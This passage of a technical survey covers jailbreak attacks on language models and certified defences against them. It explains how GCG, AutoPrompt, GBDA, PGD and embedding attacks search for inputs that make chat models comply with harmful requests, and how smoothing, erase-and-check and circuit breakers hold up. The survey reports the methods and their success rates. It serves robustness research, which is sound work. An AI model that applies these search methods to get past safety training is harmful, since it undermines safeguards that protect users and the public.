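With GPT-4o as the filter and random replacement tokens instead of masks, the average certified size on 50 AdvBench requests was 2.02 tokens. Chen and colleagues also tested a suffix setting, in which they fixed the first ten tokens of the request and added padding at the end. In that setting, the same method with Llama-3-8B certified an average of 6.41 replaced tokens. This figure counts replacements after the fixed tokens, not the length of a suffix an attacker could add.

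Even these certified sizes require the filter to block a request if more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks harmful. Raising the threshold to one in ten reduced the average certified size to zero. The certificates used a million copies per request, and computing the full set took about two weeks on eight data-centre GPUs. A live filter would presumably need tens of thousands of copies per request to use the guarantee.

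Better proofs would not help much with short requests. Chen and colleagues estimated, for each request, the smallest number of tokens whose removal would make it harmless. The average was 3.12. A correct filter has to change its verdict once those tokens are gone, so it can keep the same verdict for only 2.12 replacements on average. GPT-4o's 2.02 is already close to that limit. The estimates come from their own annotations, but the reasoning is sound, because replacing two or three words can turn a request for malware into a request for a recipe.

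Two papers extend smoothing further. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) randomly removes parts of the input but leaves the chat template intact, since the application needs it. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a general analysis meant to apply to any smoothing defence. Certifying a generated reply remains much harder than certifying a filter. Chen and colleagues show how to set up a proof for generated replies but expect that useful guarantees may need more information about the model's internals.

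### Which edits a certificate for embeddings would cover

Smoothing began with images, where the noise is Gaussian and the perturbation set is a ball. The same proof works for embeddings. If a share $p_A$ of noisy copies gets the right decision and the attacker moves the input by a distance $r$, the share is still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p_A = 0.999$, a majority of copies stays right up to a distance of about $3.1\sigma$.

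The distance between tokens determines whether this guarantee covers any edit that a person could type. A small radius may not cover even one changed token, as the spacing in BERT-tiny showed. To cover a swap between tokens at distance $D$, a defender needs noise of about $D/3$ on every coordinate, and the model must still be right on 99.9% of the noisy copies. Covering ten such swaps needs a radius $\sqrt{10}$ times as large, and no radius covers an added suffix.

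The text certificates also have gaps, which differ from one certificate to another. LipsLev covers deleting one letter, but the token certificate of Chen and colleagues may not, because losing a letter can change how many tokens a word has and the certificate allows only replacements, not insertions or deletions. Changing "film" to "movie" is one replacement if each word is a single token, and interval bounds cover it if the pair is on the synonym list. It takes more than the two character edits that LipsLev covers. Erase-and-check covers neither change, since the edited prompt no longer contains the original request.

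The proof for erase-and-check does not depend on the suffix being made of tokens, so it would also hold for a suffix of arbitrary vectors, provided the filter runs on the same input. This generality has little practical value, because anyone who can write vectors into the model can also switch off the filter.

### Free suffixes and rewritten requests

Jailbreakers can append a paragraph or reword the whole request, and a certificate for a few edits covers neither. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested rewording with 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, such as role-play scenarios, on six open-weight models. The prompts succeeded an average of 13.3% of the time without a defence, compared with 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with erase-and-check.

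Changing a few letters doesn't alter what a role-play scenario asks for, and the scenario has no suffix to erase. In all 1,800 erase-and-check runs, the filter gave the same verdict on every shortened version of a prompt, so erasing never exposed a hidden request. The averages are unreliable because they depend almost entirely on two of the six models; the other four refused all 100 prompts without any defence. Erase-and-check only blocks prompts, so it cannot raise the attack success rate, yet the rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0 to 11% when it was used. This rise must come from random variation between runs or errors by the judge, so differences of two percentage points mean very little.

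Erase-and-check is a good defense against adversarial suffixes. It places no limit on what the suffix contains, and the number of checks grows only in proportion to the suffix length covered, so a defender could check the prompt cut off at every possible point. This would cause more false alarms, since a long harmless document may begin with a passage that looks harmful by itself.

The proofs offer less protection against rewritten requests. The theorem holds for any $P$ that the filter flags, including a role-play scenario, so when the filter improves, the guarantee extends to every suffixed version of the prompts it newly catches. But the theorem doesn't establish whether the filter will recognise a rewritten request, which has to be tested. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM halved the success of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request fluently, on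 Vicuna and GPT-4, although SmoothLLM's guarantee doesn't cover this attack. Kumar and colleagues leave certificates for changes to the request itself to future work, and Chen and colleagues suggest that such proofs may need to measure distance by meaning instead of by counting tokens.

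## How attacks search for working token sequences

Where no certificate applies, the only way to estimate a model's robustness is to attack it, and a poor search makes a weak model look strong. An attacker who controls embeddings can move them step by step down the gradient of a loss. If the attacker can only choose tokens, they can still compute this gradient but can't follow it directly, because a step almost never ends at a token's embedding.

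Both attackers often minimise the same loss. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the paper that introduced GCG, use

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y^{\star}\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the complete input and $y^{\star}$ is the opening of a compliant reply. They leave the rest of the reply open, since a model that begins by agreeing usually goes on to answer. The opening also restates the request. If the target were only the word "Sure", the search could succeed with a suffix that changes the subject to something harmless.

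### A worked example with four tokens

Suppose that an embedding has only two numbers, that the loss at the point $(x, y)$ is $(x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2$, and that the current token, O, sits at (0, 0), where the loss is 2. The gradient there is (−2, −2). The vocabulary has three other tokens. Multiplying the gradient by the displacement to each of them gives the predicted change in loss:

| Token | Position | Predicted change | True change | Loss after the swap |
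|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3) | −12 | +6 | 8 |
| B | (1, 0) | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| C | (−1, 1) | 0 | +2 | 4 |

The prediction assumes that the slope at O stays the same all the way to the new token. For B, which is close to O, it at least gets the sign of the change in loss right. A has the best prediction and lies directly downhill from O, but it is far past the minimum, so swapping to it would raise the loss from 2 to 8.

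Gradient descent on the embedding reaches (1, 1), where the loss is 0, but the best token, B, has a loss of 1. No search over tokens can do better, because no token lies at a point with a lower loss.

An attacker could also follow the gradient and round to the nearest token. Rounding after every step fails if the steps are short. A step of a tenth of the gradient leads to (0.2, 0.2), which rounds back to O, so the search never moves. Rounding once at the end works here, but only because the loss depends only on distance from (1, 1), so the nearest token, B, also has the lowest loss. If errors in $y$ counted nine times as much, rounding would still choose B, with a loss of 9, even though C would have a loss of 4.

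### Testing the swaps that the gradient proposes

Some attacks use the gradient only to choose which swaps to try. *HotFlip* ranks every possible character swap in a text after one forward pass (running the model) and one backward pass (computing the gradient), instead of running the model once for every swap.

To combine several edits, it uses beam search, which keeps the $b$ most promising edited texts at each step and edits each of them further. A search for $r$ edits takes on the order of $br$ forward and backward passes, whereas testing every swap would take on the order of $brL|V|$ passes, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ the size of the alphabet. Changing at most a tenth of the characters made a news classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of texts.

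*HotFlip* adds up estimated changes without checking them. *White-to-Black* (2019) also runs the model on the edited sentences, because the estimates can be wrong. This is slower, but it would rule out A in the example.

*AutoPrompt* (2020) applied the idea to prompts for language models. At one position in the prompt, it scores every token in the vocabulary by the product of its embedding and the gradient, then tests the $k$ tokens with the best scores. Scoring the whole vocabulary takes about as much compute as one forward and one backward pass. In the example, $k = 1$ would test only A, while $k = 2$ would also test B and find the best token.

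GCG makes one change to this procedure. Each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at every position of the suffix and list the $k$ most promising tokens for each position.
2. Draw a random sample of single-token swaps from all these lists.
3. Run the model on each sampled suffix and compute its exact loss.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss, then start again from the new suffix.

At each step, *AutoPrompt* chooses one position in advance and tests swaps only there, even if no swap at that position helps. GCG tests the same number of swaps but spreads them over the whole suffix.

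An attack that changes one token at a time can get stuck at a sequence where no single swap lowers the loss, even though changing two tokens together would. The published version of GCG makes the best swap it tested even if that swap raises the loss, which can get the search unstuck.

### Blending tokens and returning to real ones

A relaxation lets the attacker use gradient descent by replacing the choice of a token with a blend. Each position gets a weight $\pi_j$ for every token $j$ in the vocabulary, and the model receives the average embedding

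$$e(\pi) = \sum_j \pi_j\, e(j).$$

The weights are at least zero and add up to 1. The set of all such weightings is called the probability simplex, and each of its corners puts all the weight on one real token.

The hard part is converting a blend back to a corner, which is a single token. In the example, a blend of two thirds O and one third A lies at (1, 1) and has a loss of 0, but keeping only its heaviest token gives O, where the search started. A blend of one half B, one quarter A and one quarter C lies at the same point, and its heaviest token is B. Both blends have the same loss, so gradient descent doesn't favor the one that gives B.

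Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, deal with this by adding randomness. Their method, GBDA, learns a score $\Theta_j$ for each token at each position, adds random noise $g_j$, and computes the weights as

$$\tilde\pi_j = \frac{\exp((\Theta_j + g_j)/T)}{\sum_v \exp((\Theta_v + g_v)/T)}.$$

When the temperature $T$ is low, nearly all the weight falls on one token, so the model receives something close to real text. After the optimisation, GBDA draws real tokens according to the scores and tests several draws, because some can fail even when the smoothed loss is minimal. GBDA cut a BERT news classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%.

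*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduces PEZ, a method that keeps a continuous copy of the prompt. At each step, PEZ rounds the copy to the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient at those tokens, and applies that gradient to the continuous copy, so small steps accumulate. With steps of a tenth of the gradient in the example, the copy moves to (0.2, 0.2), (0.4, 0.4) and then (0.6, 0.6), where the nearest token changes from O to B. The idea comes from training neural networks whose weights can take only a few values. Wen and colleagues designed PEZ mainly for image prompts and text classification, not for jailbreaks.

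Zou and colleagues compared these methods on two chat models, using two tests of 100 items each. In the first test, the attacker chose 20 tokens and had to make the model output a given harmful string exactly. In the second, the attacker added 20 tokens to a harmful request and succeeded if the model made any reasonable attempt to carry it out, with people judging the output where necessary.

| Method | Vicuna-7B, exact strings | Vicuna-7B, requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat, exact strings | Llama-2-7B-Chat, requests |
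|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 3% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 57% | 56% |

Spreading the tests over all positions helped most when the target was an exact string. These strings averaged 16 tokens, so GCG often forced the model to output nearly as many tokens as the attack controlled in the input. Fort forced far fewer output tokens per controlled token, but used random targets and a weaker search.

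The relaxation attacks GBDA and PEZ did poorly against chat models. Later versions did much better by moving the blends of tokens towards single tokens during the search.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, optimize the token weights directly. After each gradient step, they move the weights to the nearest point on the simplex, where all weights are non-negative and sum to 1. They do this by subtracting the same amount from every weight and setting negative results to zero. For example, weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.65, 0.35 and 0. This removes most tokens from the blend, and a second projection pushes it further towards a single token. At every step, the method also forms a real text from the token with the largest weight at each position, measures its loss, and keeps the best text found so far. In one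 run on Falcon-7B-instruct, the number of tokens with any weight fell from about 65,000 to about 10 per position.

Given 60 seconds per request on Vicuna 1.3 7B, this attack succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. The judge only looked for refusal phrases. Each step of the new attack takes little compute, so it completed about 1,700 steps in that time, while GCG completed about 18. The comparison somewhat favours the new attack, because its times are averages over 25 requests processed together and the researchers tuned it on this model with half of the test requests. GBDA's 40% is ten times its success rate in the earlier comparison. The two comparisons used different model versions, tuning and judges, so neither figure reliably measures how well GBDA works.

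Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, blend fewer tokens at each position as the attack improves. If the model mispredicts $q$ tokens of the target opening, each position may blend about $e^q$ tokens, which is about 20 for three errors and one for none. They also identify a likely weakness of methods that, like GBDA, compute weights from scores with an exponential formula. The gradient for a token's score is proportional to the token's current weight, so a token whose weight has fallen almost to zero can hardly regain it.

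On 520 AdvBench requests, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, their attack succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat 96.2% of the time, compared with 53.8% for GCG. It took 11.1 minutes per request, compared with 20.6 for GCG. A version that finishes with a short run of GCG took 8.2 minutes and had about the same success rate.

### Why rounding an optimised vector fails

These methods all keep the search close to real tokens because a freely optimised vector usually fails when rounded to one. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, from October 2025, examined this failure for an attack that keeps a model reasoning indefinitely. The attack puts one optimised vector before a maths problem, making the model likely to write "Wait" or "But" after each step. With the vector, R1-Llama, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, ran to the 4,000-token limit on all 50 school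 maths problems tested, compared with 2% of them without it.

Replacing the optimised vector with the nearest token's embedding raised the attack's loss back to roughly its level before optimisation. The researchers then trained two vectors separately and measured the loss along the line between them. The loss stayed low near both ends, so the attack tolerated small shifts. When they rounded each point to the nearest token's embedding, the loss was high along the whole line, including at the ends.

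Two attempted repairs also failed. The first added random noise during the optimisation, which should produce a vector that tolerates larger shifts. The optimisation still converged with noise about ten times the spread of the model's embedding values, but the rounded vectors didn't work. The vectors may have grown so large that the noise had little effect, which would also have moved them further from every token. The second repair rounded the vectors at regular intervals during the optimisation, but the loss jumped each time, and the jumps did not get smaller.

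The researchers finally overwrote a token's embedding inside the model with their vector. They achieved their 100% success rate on four models this way, so it doesn't apply to someone typing text into an unaltered model.

An attacker with only one position to fill doesn't need to round and could test all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in R1-Llama's vocabulary on a given problem.

### Searching without gradients

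Some attacks use only the model's outputs, not its weights. Random search changes a token at random and keeps the change if the loss falls, which in the example finds B one time in three. Beam search can also use measured losses instead of predicted ones. Genetic search keeps a population of prompts, combines parts of the better ones and adds random changes. Most of these methods need a numerical score for each input, such as the probability of the target reply, because the attacker can't tell from a plain refusal whether the last change helped.

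Testing everything is expensive with a large vocabulary. A 20-token suffix with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 640,000 single-token swaps. A standard GCG run takes about 257,000 forward passes in total, so it costs less than half as much as one exhaustive step. (Hu and colleagues print ten times this figure for GCG, but their own cost comparison works only with the smaller one.)

Gradients helped attacks on classifiers. *HotFlip* did much more damage than trying random character changes and keeping the useful ones. Guo and colleagues report that BERT-Attack, a strong word-replacement attack that doesn't use gradients, reduced a news classifier's accuracy to 10.6%, while the gradient-based GBDA reduced it to 2.5%.

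Results on chat models are less consistent. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GCG with AutoDAN, a genetic search that keeps its prompts meaningful. AutoDAN was slightly ahead on Vicuna-7B (100% against 98%) and Mistral-7B (96% against 92%), but well behind on Llama-2-7B-Chat (26% against 54%). The two attacks also search different kinds of text, so this comparison can't show how much the gradient alone helps.

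### Changes to the search in 2026

GCG predicts the effect of a swap from how well the direction to the new token matches the downhill direction and how far the new token is from the current one. A distant token can therefore rank highly even if its direction is poor. Xu and colleagues instead keep the tokens whose direction matches best, then favour those with larger predicted decreases in loss.

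On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this change alone raised GCG's success rate from 55% to 65% and cut the average number of steps from 702 to 620. A reply counted as a success only if it passed a check for refusal phrases, a GPT-4 Turbo judge and a human reviewer. The success rates in this comparison are all multiples of 5%, which suggests a test of about 20 requests, so the ten-point gain would amount to two requests. Xu and colleagues found a similar gain when they added the change to an improved version of GCG.

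The new ranking would not fix the four-token example, because token A lies exactly in the downhill direction. It would still rank first, and only testing it would show that it overshoots. Changing the loss had a larger effect than changing the ranking. When Xu and colleagues also penalised refusals that follow an agreeable opening, and dropped a target phrase in which the model admits that its answer is harmful, the success rate rose to 100% in 261 steps.

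In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on 100 AdvBench requests, varying whether its tokens went before or after the request and using GPT-4 as the judge. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack succeeded 60% of the time with the tokens before the request and 45% with them after it. Placing them after the request worked better on Mistral-7B, where the success rate was 94%, compared with 71% for placing them before.

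They also moved finished blocks to the other end of the request. For Vicuna-7B, blocks optimised as prefixes succeeded 83% of the time as prefixes, and 99% of the time when success in either position counted. Trying a second position would raise the rate somewhat even if position didn't matter, but most of the other models gained far less from it. A robustness test that uses only suffixes can therefore miss attacks of the same length that work as prefixes.

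In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) avoid the backward pass by fitting a linear regression that predicts the gradient from the model's internal vectors at an intermediate layer. GCG uses this prediction to propose swaps but still tests each one with the exact loss. On HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-3B 50.9% of the time with predicted gradients and 49.4% with exact ones. Where the attacks had any success, predicted gradients gave 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second. These speeds exclude the time needed to train the regression, which must be repeated for each model and type of request.

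Rough gradients seem to be good enough because the tests correct their mistakes, but it is still unclear how much the gradient adds to the tests. Ciosek and colleagues included a baseline that gives each request one random suffix, with no search. It succeeded 5.9% of the time on Qwen2.5-3B, so searching clearly helped there. On Llama-2-7B, it succeeded 8.1% of the time, almost half of GCG's 17.2%. Some of those successes may be requests that the model would have answered anyway, or errors by the judge. Measuring the gradient's contribution would require running GCG's usual tests on random proposals, which this baseline does not do.

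### One attack, one model, different success rates

GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat depends on who measures it:

| Test | Requests | Judge | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | Reasonable attempt, with human judgement | 56% |
| Hu and colleagues | 520 from AdvBench | HarmBench classifier | 53.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | A selection from AdvBench | Refusal phrases, GPT-4 Turbo, then people | 54% |
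| Eddoubi and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | GPT-4 | 40% |

The 17.2% that Ciosek and colleagues measured is lower still, on HarmBench requests, which cover a wider range of topics.

Search time also varies by model. In tests by Hu and colleagues, GCG averaged 3.0 minutes per request on Vicuna-7B and 20.6 minutes on Llama-2-7B-Chat, so a short time limit makes the Llama model look safer than it is.

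GCG succeeded on about 55% of requests in three of the four AdvBench tests, but the model can be broken on a larger share. Hu and colleagues reached 96.2% on the same requests with slightly less computation than GCG, and Xu and colleagues reached 100% on the requests they tested. Working suffixes existed for nearly all the requests on which GCG failed.

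## Experiments that attack the same models with text and with continuous inputs

In mid-2023, existing text attacks mostly failed on chat models, either because the models were robust or because the attacks were bad at finding inputs that would break them. Carlini and colleagues tried to find out which by attacking language models through text and through images, which an attacker can adjust almost continuously.

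### Text and images on Vicuna

Each text trial began with a harmless conversation and a toxic phrase of one to three tokens that the attacker wanted the model to output. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens before or after the user's question. The two attacks were GBDA, which optimises blends of tokens, and ARCA, a token search stronger than earlier ones such as HotFlip.

| Model | Training | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after it | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
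|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None for chat or safety | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | Chat only | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | Chat and safety | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Safety training can't explain all of Vicuna's apparent robustness in this table. When the tokens came before the question, LLaMA was about as robust without safety training. The training does seem to have helped when the tokens came after the question. There, ARCA succeeded 61% of the time on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna, and GBDA succeeded 10% of the time on LLaMA and 1% on Vicuna.

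By contrast, Carlini and colleagues' attack succeeded every time on models that accept images. In these models, an encoder turns the image into vectors, and a further layer maps those vectors into the space of token embeddings. Mini GPT-4, for example, passes images to Vicuna this way without changing Vicuna's weights. The attack started from an image of random noise and followed the gradient for up to 500 steps, with no real limit on how much the pixels could change. It was tested on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4. LLaVA needed the smallest change to the image, between a fifth and a third of what the others needed.

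So some vectors make Vicuna output toxic phrases. That doesn't prove that any text does, because images can produce vectors that match no token.

### A search test with known answers

To test the attacks themselves, Carlini and colleagues built problems that they knew had a solution. They put many different token sequences in front of a piece of Wikipedia text and recorded which token the model produced next. For example, the next token after "Barack" is almost always "Obama", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the model will probably close the bracket instead. They then chose an output that only about one sequence in a million produced and tested whether each attack could find a sequence that produced it. Brute force had already found one, so a perfect search would score 100%.

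ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. If one sequence in a million works, a million random sequences will include a solution about 63% of the time, so random guessing would beat both attacks, although it would need a million runs of the model.

The test used only GPT-2 and harmless target words, because brute force on larger models required too much compute. It therefore doesn't show that working prompts existed for Vicuna. But the attacks missed most of the solutions even on GPT-2, which is easier to attack, so their failure on Vicuna was hardly any evidence that Vicuna was robust.

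Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might get harmful output from an aligned model. GCG appeared the following month and made Vicuna-7B comply with almost every harmful request. It also usually made the model output exact harmful strings, which were far longer than the phrases ARCA had failed to elicit. The conjecture was therefore right, at least for Vicuna, and earlier attacks had failed mostly because their search methods were too weak.

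### Embedding attacks on Llama 2

Llama-2-7B-Chat was harder for GCG, which succeeded on 56% of requests in its original test. The same year, Schwinn and colleagues attacked this model by changing the input embeddings, with no limit on distance. The model began its reply with the agreeable opening they wanted on 100% of AdvBench requests, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes, whereas a full GCG run takes about 257,000 forward passes.

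The attacks do differ in how much computation they need, but the two percentages measure different things. GCG's 56% counts replies that made a reasonable attempt at the harmful task, while the 100% is based only on how replies began.

*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) measured success on the same model in two stricter ways. One checks the reply at the first attack step where the model gives the target opening, and counts a success if that reply contains no refusal phrase. The other runs the attack for 200 steps, checks a reply at every tenth step, and counts a success if any of those replies contains no refusal phrase.

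| Vectors added to the request | Success at the first agreeable reply | Success at any checked step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8% | 89.4% |
| 5 | 58.8% | 96.7% |
| 20 | 68.5% | 100% |

With 20 vectors, counting every checked step raises the success rate from 68.5% to 100%. On Vicuna, the same change raises it from 93.3% to 97.9%, so the choice of measure also affects the measured gap between the two models.

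The 68.5% is the fairer comparison with GCG's 56%, because GCG's test used one finished suffix per request. But embeddings can achieve more than 68.5%, since Hu and colleagues later reached 96.2% on the same model and requests using only real tokens.

Schwinn and colleagues also placed the agreeable opening in the model's reply and let the model continue from there, an advantage that a typed attack doesn't have. In later tests on Llama-3-8B, this technique, called prefilling, succeeded 84.9% of the time by itself, compared with 80.4% for an embedding attack. Some of the successes on Llama 2 may therefore be due to the supplied opening.

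A check for refusal phrases also can't distinguish a harmful answer from nonsense. Schwinn and colleagues addressed this by measuring the replies' perplexity, which was lower under attack than without it. Low perplexity rules out random gibberish but not repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Scores from their toxicity classifier rose significantly under attack for Llama 2's replies but did not change significantly for Vicuna's.

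A single embedding attack tuned on 130 requests succeeded on 93.6% of the other 390, while fine-tuning the model's weights to remove its safety training reached 88.8%. Anyone able to run the embedding attack could also fine-tune the model, so the attack mostly lets them do what they already could with fewer resources.

Their experiment on forgotten knowledge shows how much repeated tries can matter. Other researchers had trained a version of Llama 2 to forget Harry Potter, and it answered only 3.6% of 55 questions about the books correctly. The best embedding attack recovered 30.9% of the answers, where an answer counted as recovered if it appeared at any of 100 steps. But asking the plain question 100 times, with some randomness in the model's word choice, recovered 27.8%, so most of the gain didn't require changing the input.

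### Shifting the request's own embeddings

*Soft Prompt Threats* appends vectors to the request and leaves the request unchanged. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) instead shifts the embeddings of the tokens already in the prompt and penalizes large shifts. The shifts are so small that rounding each vector to the nearest token gives back the original prompt exactly.

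They compared this with appended embeddings, with GCG, and with BEAST, which builds a suffix by beam search. A reply counted as harmful only if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both judged it so. On 520 AdvBench requests, the success rates were:

| Model | Shifted embeddings | Appended embeddings | GCG | BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 78.7% | 46.2% | 29.0% | 24.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 71.7% | 49.2% | 37.5% | 5.6% |
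| Qwen3-4B | 72.7% | 18.3% | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.6% | 18.1% | 23.5% | 15.2% |

GCG's success rates are low here partly because the judges are strict. When any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, GCG scored 81.4% on Vicuna and 55.4% on Llama 2, close to the 56% in its original test. One Vicuna response counted as a success was the string "xd" repeated 256 times. On Llama-3.2, stricter judging lowered the success rate of appended embeddings even more, from 82.7% to 18.1%.

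On Llama-3.2, the appended embeddings also did worse than GCG. If both attacks filled the same number of positions, the embedding search must have missed better inputs. Li and colleagues suggest that the appended vectors often stopped the model from refusing without getting it to write anything coherent. That points to a poor objective, because the optimiser was set only to produce the opening of a response and may have done that well.

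The large lead of the shifted embeddings is harder to interpret. This attack gets up to four passes at each request, each aiming for a reply with a different structure, while the other attacks get one. After a single pass, it scored 47.7% on Vicuna and 21.7% on Llama 2 when replies were checked for refusal phrases, well below GCG on both. That check seems to undercount this attack's successes, since it recorded only 38.7% on Qwen3 where the judges' figure was 72.7%. The extra passes may therefore explain less of the lead than the single-pass scores suggest. The attack can also alter the embeddings of the chat markers around the request, which someone typing a message can't change.

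Li and colleagues present the unchanged text as an advantage because the attack can't be seen in the prompt. But rounding the perturbed input back to text gives only the original harmful request, which the model has been trained to refuse, so the attack doesn't help someone who can only enter text.

 What the experiment does establish is that jailbreaks exist very close to a request's own embeddings, in a region that contains no other text.

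The shifted-embedding attack's rates were also similar across the four models, from 71.7% to 78.7%, while GCG's ranged from 8.5% to 37.5%. A reader could not have predicted from the shifted-embedding rates that GCG would do so much worse on Qwen3 than on Llama 2.

### Whether a fast attack can predict a slow one

Four models are too few to settle whether continuous attacks predict robustness to text attacks. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 open models, many of them versions of Llama 3 8B, on 300 harmful requests.

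The researchers first measured each model's robustness to text by running six attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN, BEAST, PAIR and a set of human-written jailbreak templates, which together produced 727 candidate prompts per request. A model failed on a request if any candidate got a reply that two safety classifiers both flagged as harmful. This test took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on one data-centre GPU.

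Beyer and colleagues then tried to predict the results with three quick tests. An embedding attack took about 5 seconds per request. Prefilling took about one second, as did direct prompting, which sends the harmful request unchanged and checks one reply.

Of the three tests, direct prompting came closest to ranking the models as the six-attack result did. Its rank correlation with that result across model families was 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order. The other two tests scored 0.90 and 0.79. The 0.90 probably belongs to the embedding attack, because Beyer and colleagues conclude that prefilling was generally the worst of the three.

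The headline figures also include a linear correlation of 0.87, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. This figure is presumably also for the embedding attack, since direct prompting had only a small linear correlation across families. Most models complied with fewer than 5% of the plain requests, even when the six attacks succeeded against them far more often. Direct prompting can therefore show which of two models is weaker, but its success rate is a poor estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

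Direct prompting also needs enough requests to rank models well. If a model complies with 1% of plain requests, a test of 50 will record no successes about 60% of the time, and several quite different models will tie at zero. With 300 requests, this happens about 5% of the time. Beyer and colleagues found that the embedding attack ranked models better than direct prompting with fewer than 50 requests, and worse with more.

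The weakest attack, the plain request, gives the best ranking, probably because it measures fairly directly the tendency to refuse that a text attack has to overcome. An embedding attack has so much control that it can overcome a strong tendency to refuse as well as a weak one.

These correlations are with the results of six attacks, run at their recommended settings and not adapted to any model's defence. If all six miss a weakness, a test that predicts their results perfectly will miss it too. This problem proved serious for circuit breakers, a defence used to train some of the models.

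### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that beginning a harmful answer disrupts their internal processing. On harmful text, the training changes the model's internal vectors until they no longer point in a similar direction to the original model's. On ordinary text, it keeps them close to the original's. This is meant to work whatever input led the model to the harmful answer.

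In its original tests, the defence held up well against both text and embedding attacks. A re-evaluation the following month reran the embedding attack on the same released models. It changed the optimiser and the starting point, which required no extra computation, and then also checked several replies for each attack.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers |
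|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2.5% | 11.2% |
| PAIR, which rewrites the request | 7.5% | 23.3% |
| Embeddings, original test | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Embeddings, new optimiser and start | 51.7% | 57.2% |
| The same, with several replies checked | 100% | 100% |

The original results already gave good reason to check the embedding attack's search. On Mistral, the attack did worse than PAIR, although Zou and colleagues describe the embedding attack as an unrealistically strong threat. This didn't prove that the search was faulty, because PAIR can rewrite the whole request and the two attacks did not fill the same positions.

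In the re-evaluation, the rise from 9.6% to 51.7% is stronger evidence than the last step to 100%, because checking several replies gives a judge more chances to make a mistake.

By mid-2024, embedding attacks had broken circuit breakers, while GCG almost never succeeded against them. One interpretation was that the defence protected against text attacks but not against attackers who could edit embedding vectors. Such a defence would still have been useful for a model that people can reach only through text.

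Better text attacks soon undermined this reading. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post about attacks on the same defence, reports that the model was moderately vulnerable when the attacker simply aimed for a different opening. An attack guided by the model's internal activations broke it easily, even when the prompt had to be fluent.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, kept GCG's search but changed its objective. Ordinary GCG makes one fixed opening of the reply more likely. They show a suffix that gave this opening a probability above 60% on the chat model Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly. Their version samples the model's replies during the attack, has a judge score them, and makes the more harmful ones more likely and the less harmful ones less likely.

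This raised the success rate on ordinary Llama 3 8B from 35% to 73%, and on the version with circuit breakers from 2% to 23%. They then started from harmful replies that the undefended model had already given, and on the requests with such replies, the success rate against circuit breakers was 50%. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the same judge guided the attack and scored the results, and the defended model often began to stutter late in its replies.

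They also replaced the swaps proposed by GCG's gradient with random ones to measure how much the gradient contributes. Random swaps did worse under the same objective. But random swaps with the new objective beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin, so the choice of objective mattered more than the gradient on this model.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench requests. The attack works entirely in text and doesn't use the target's gradients. It trains a language model to write prompts, rewarding it according to how the target responds. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they weren't exploiting the scoring. Unlike a GCG suffix, these prompts could be any length and could rewrite the request, so the jump from 2.5% to 100% reflects a larger set of allowed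 inputs as well as a better search.

The embedding attack had correctly indicated a vulnerability more than a year earlier, but it would have done the same for almost any model. Kuratov and colleagues found that a single vector can make a modern model produce hundreds of tokens, and an agreeable opening is only a dozen or so tokens long. Because nearly every open model fails this test, it is of little use for predicting which of them will resist text attacks.

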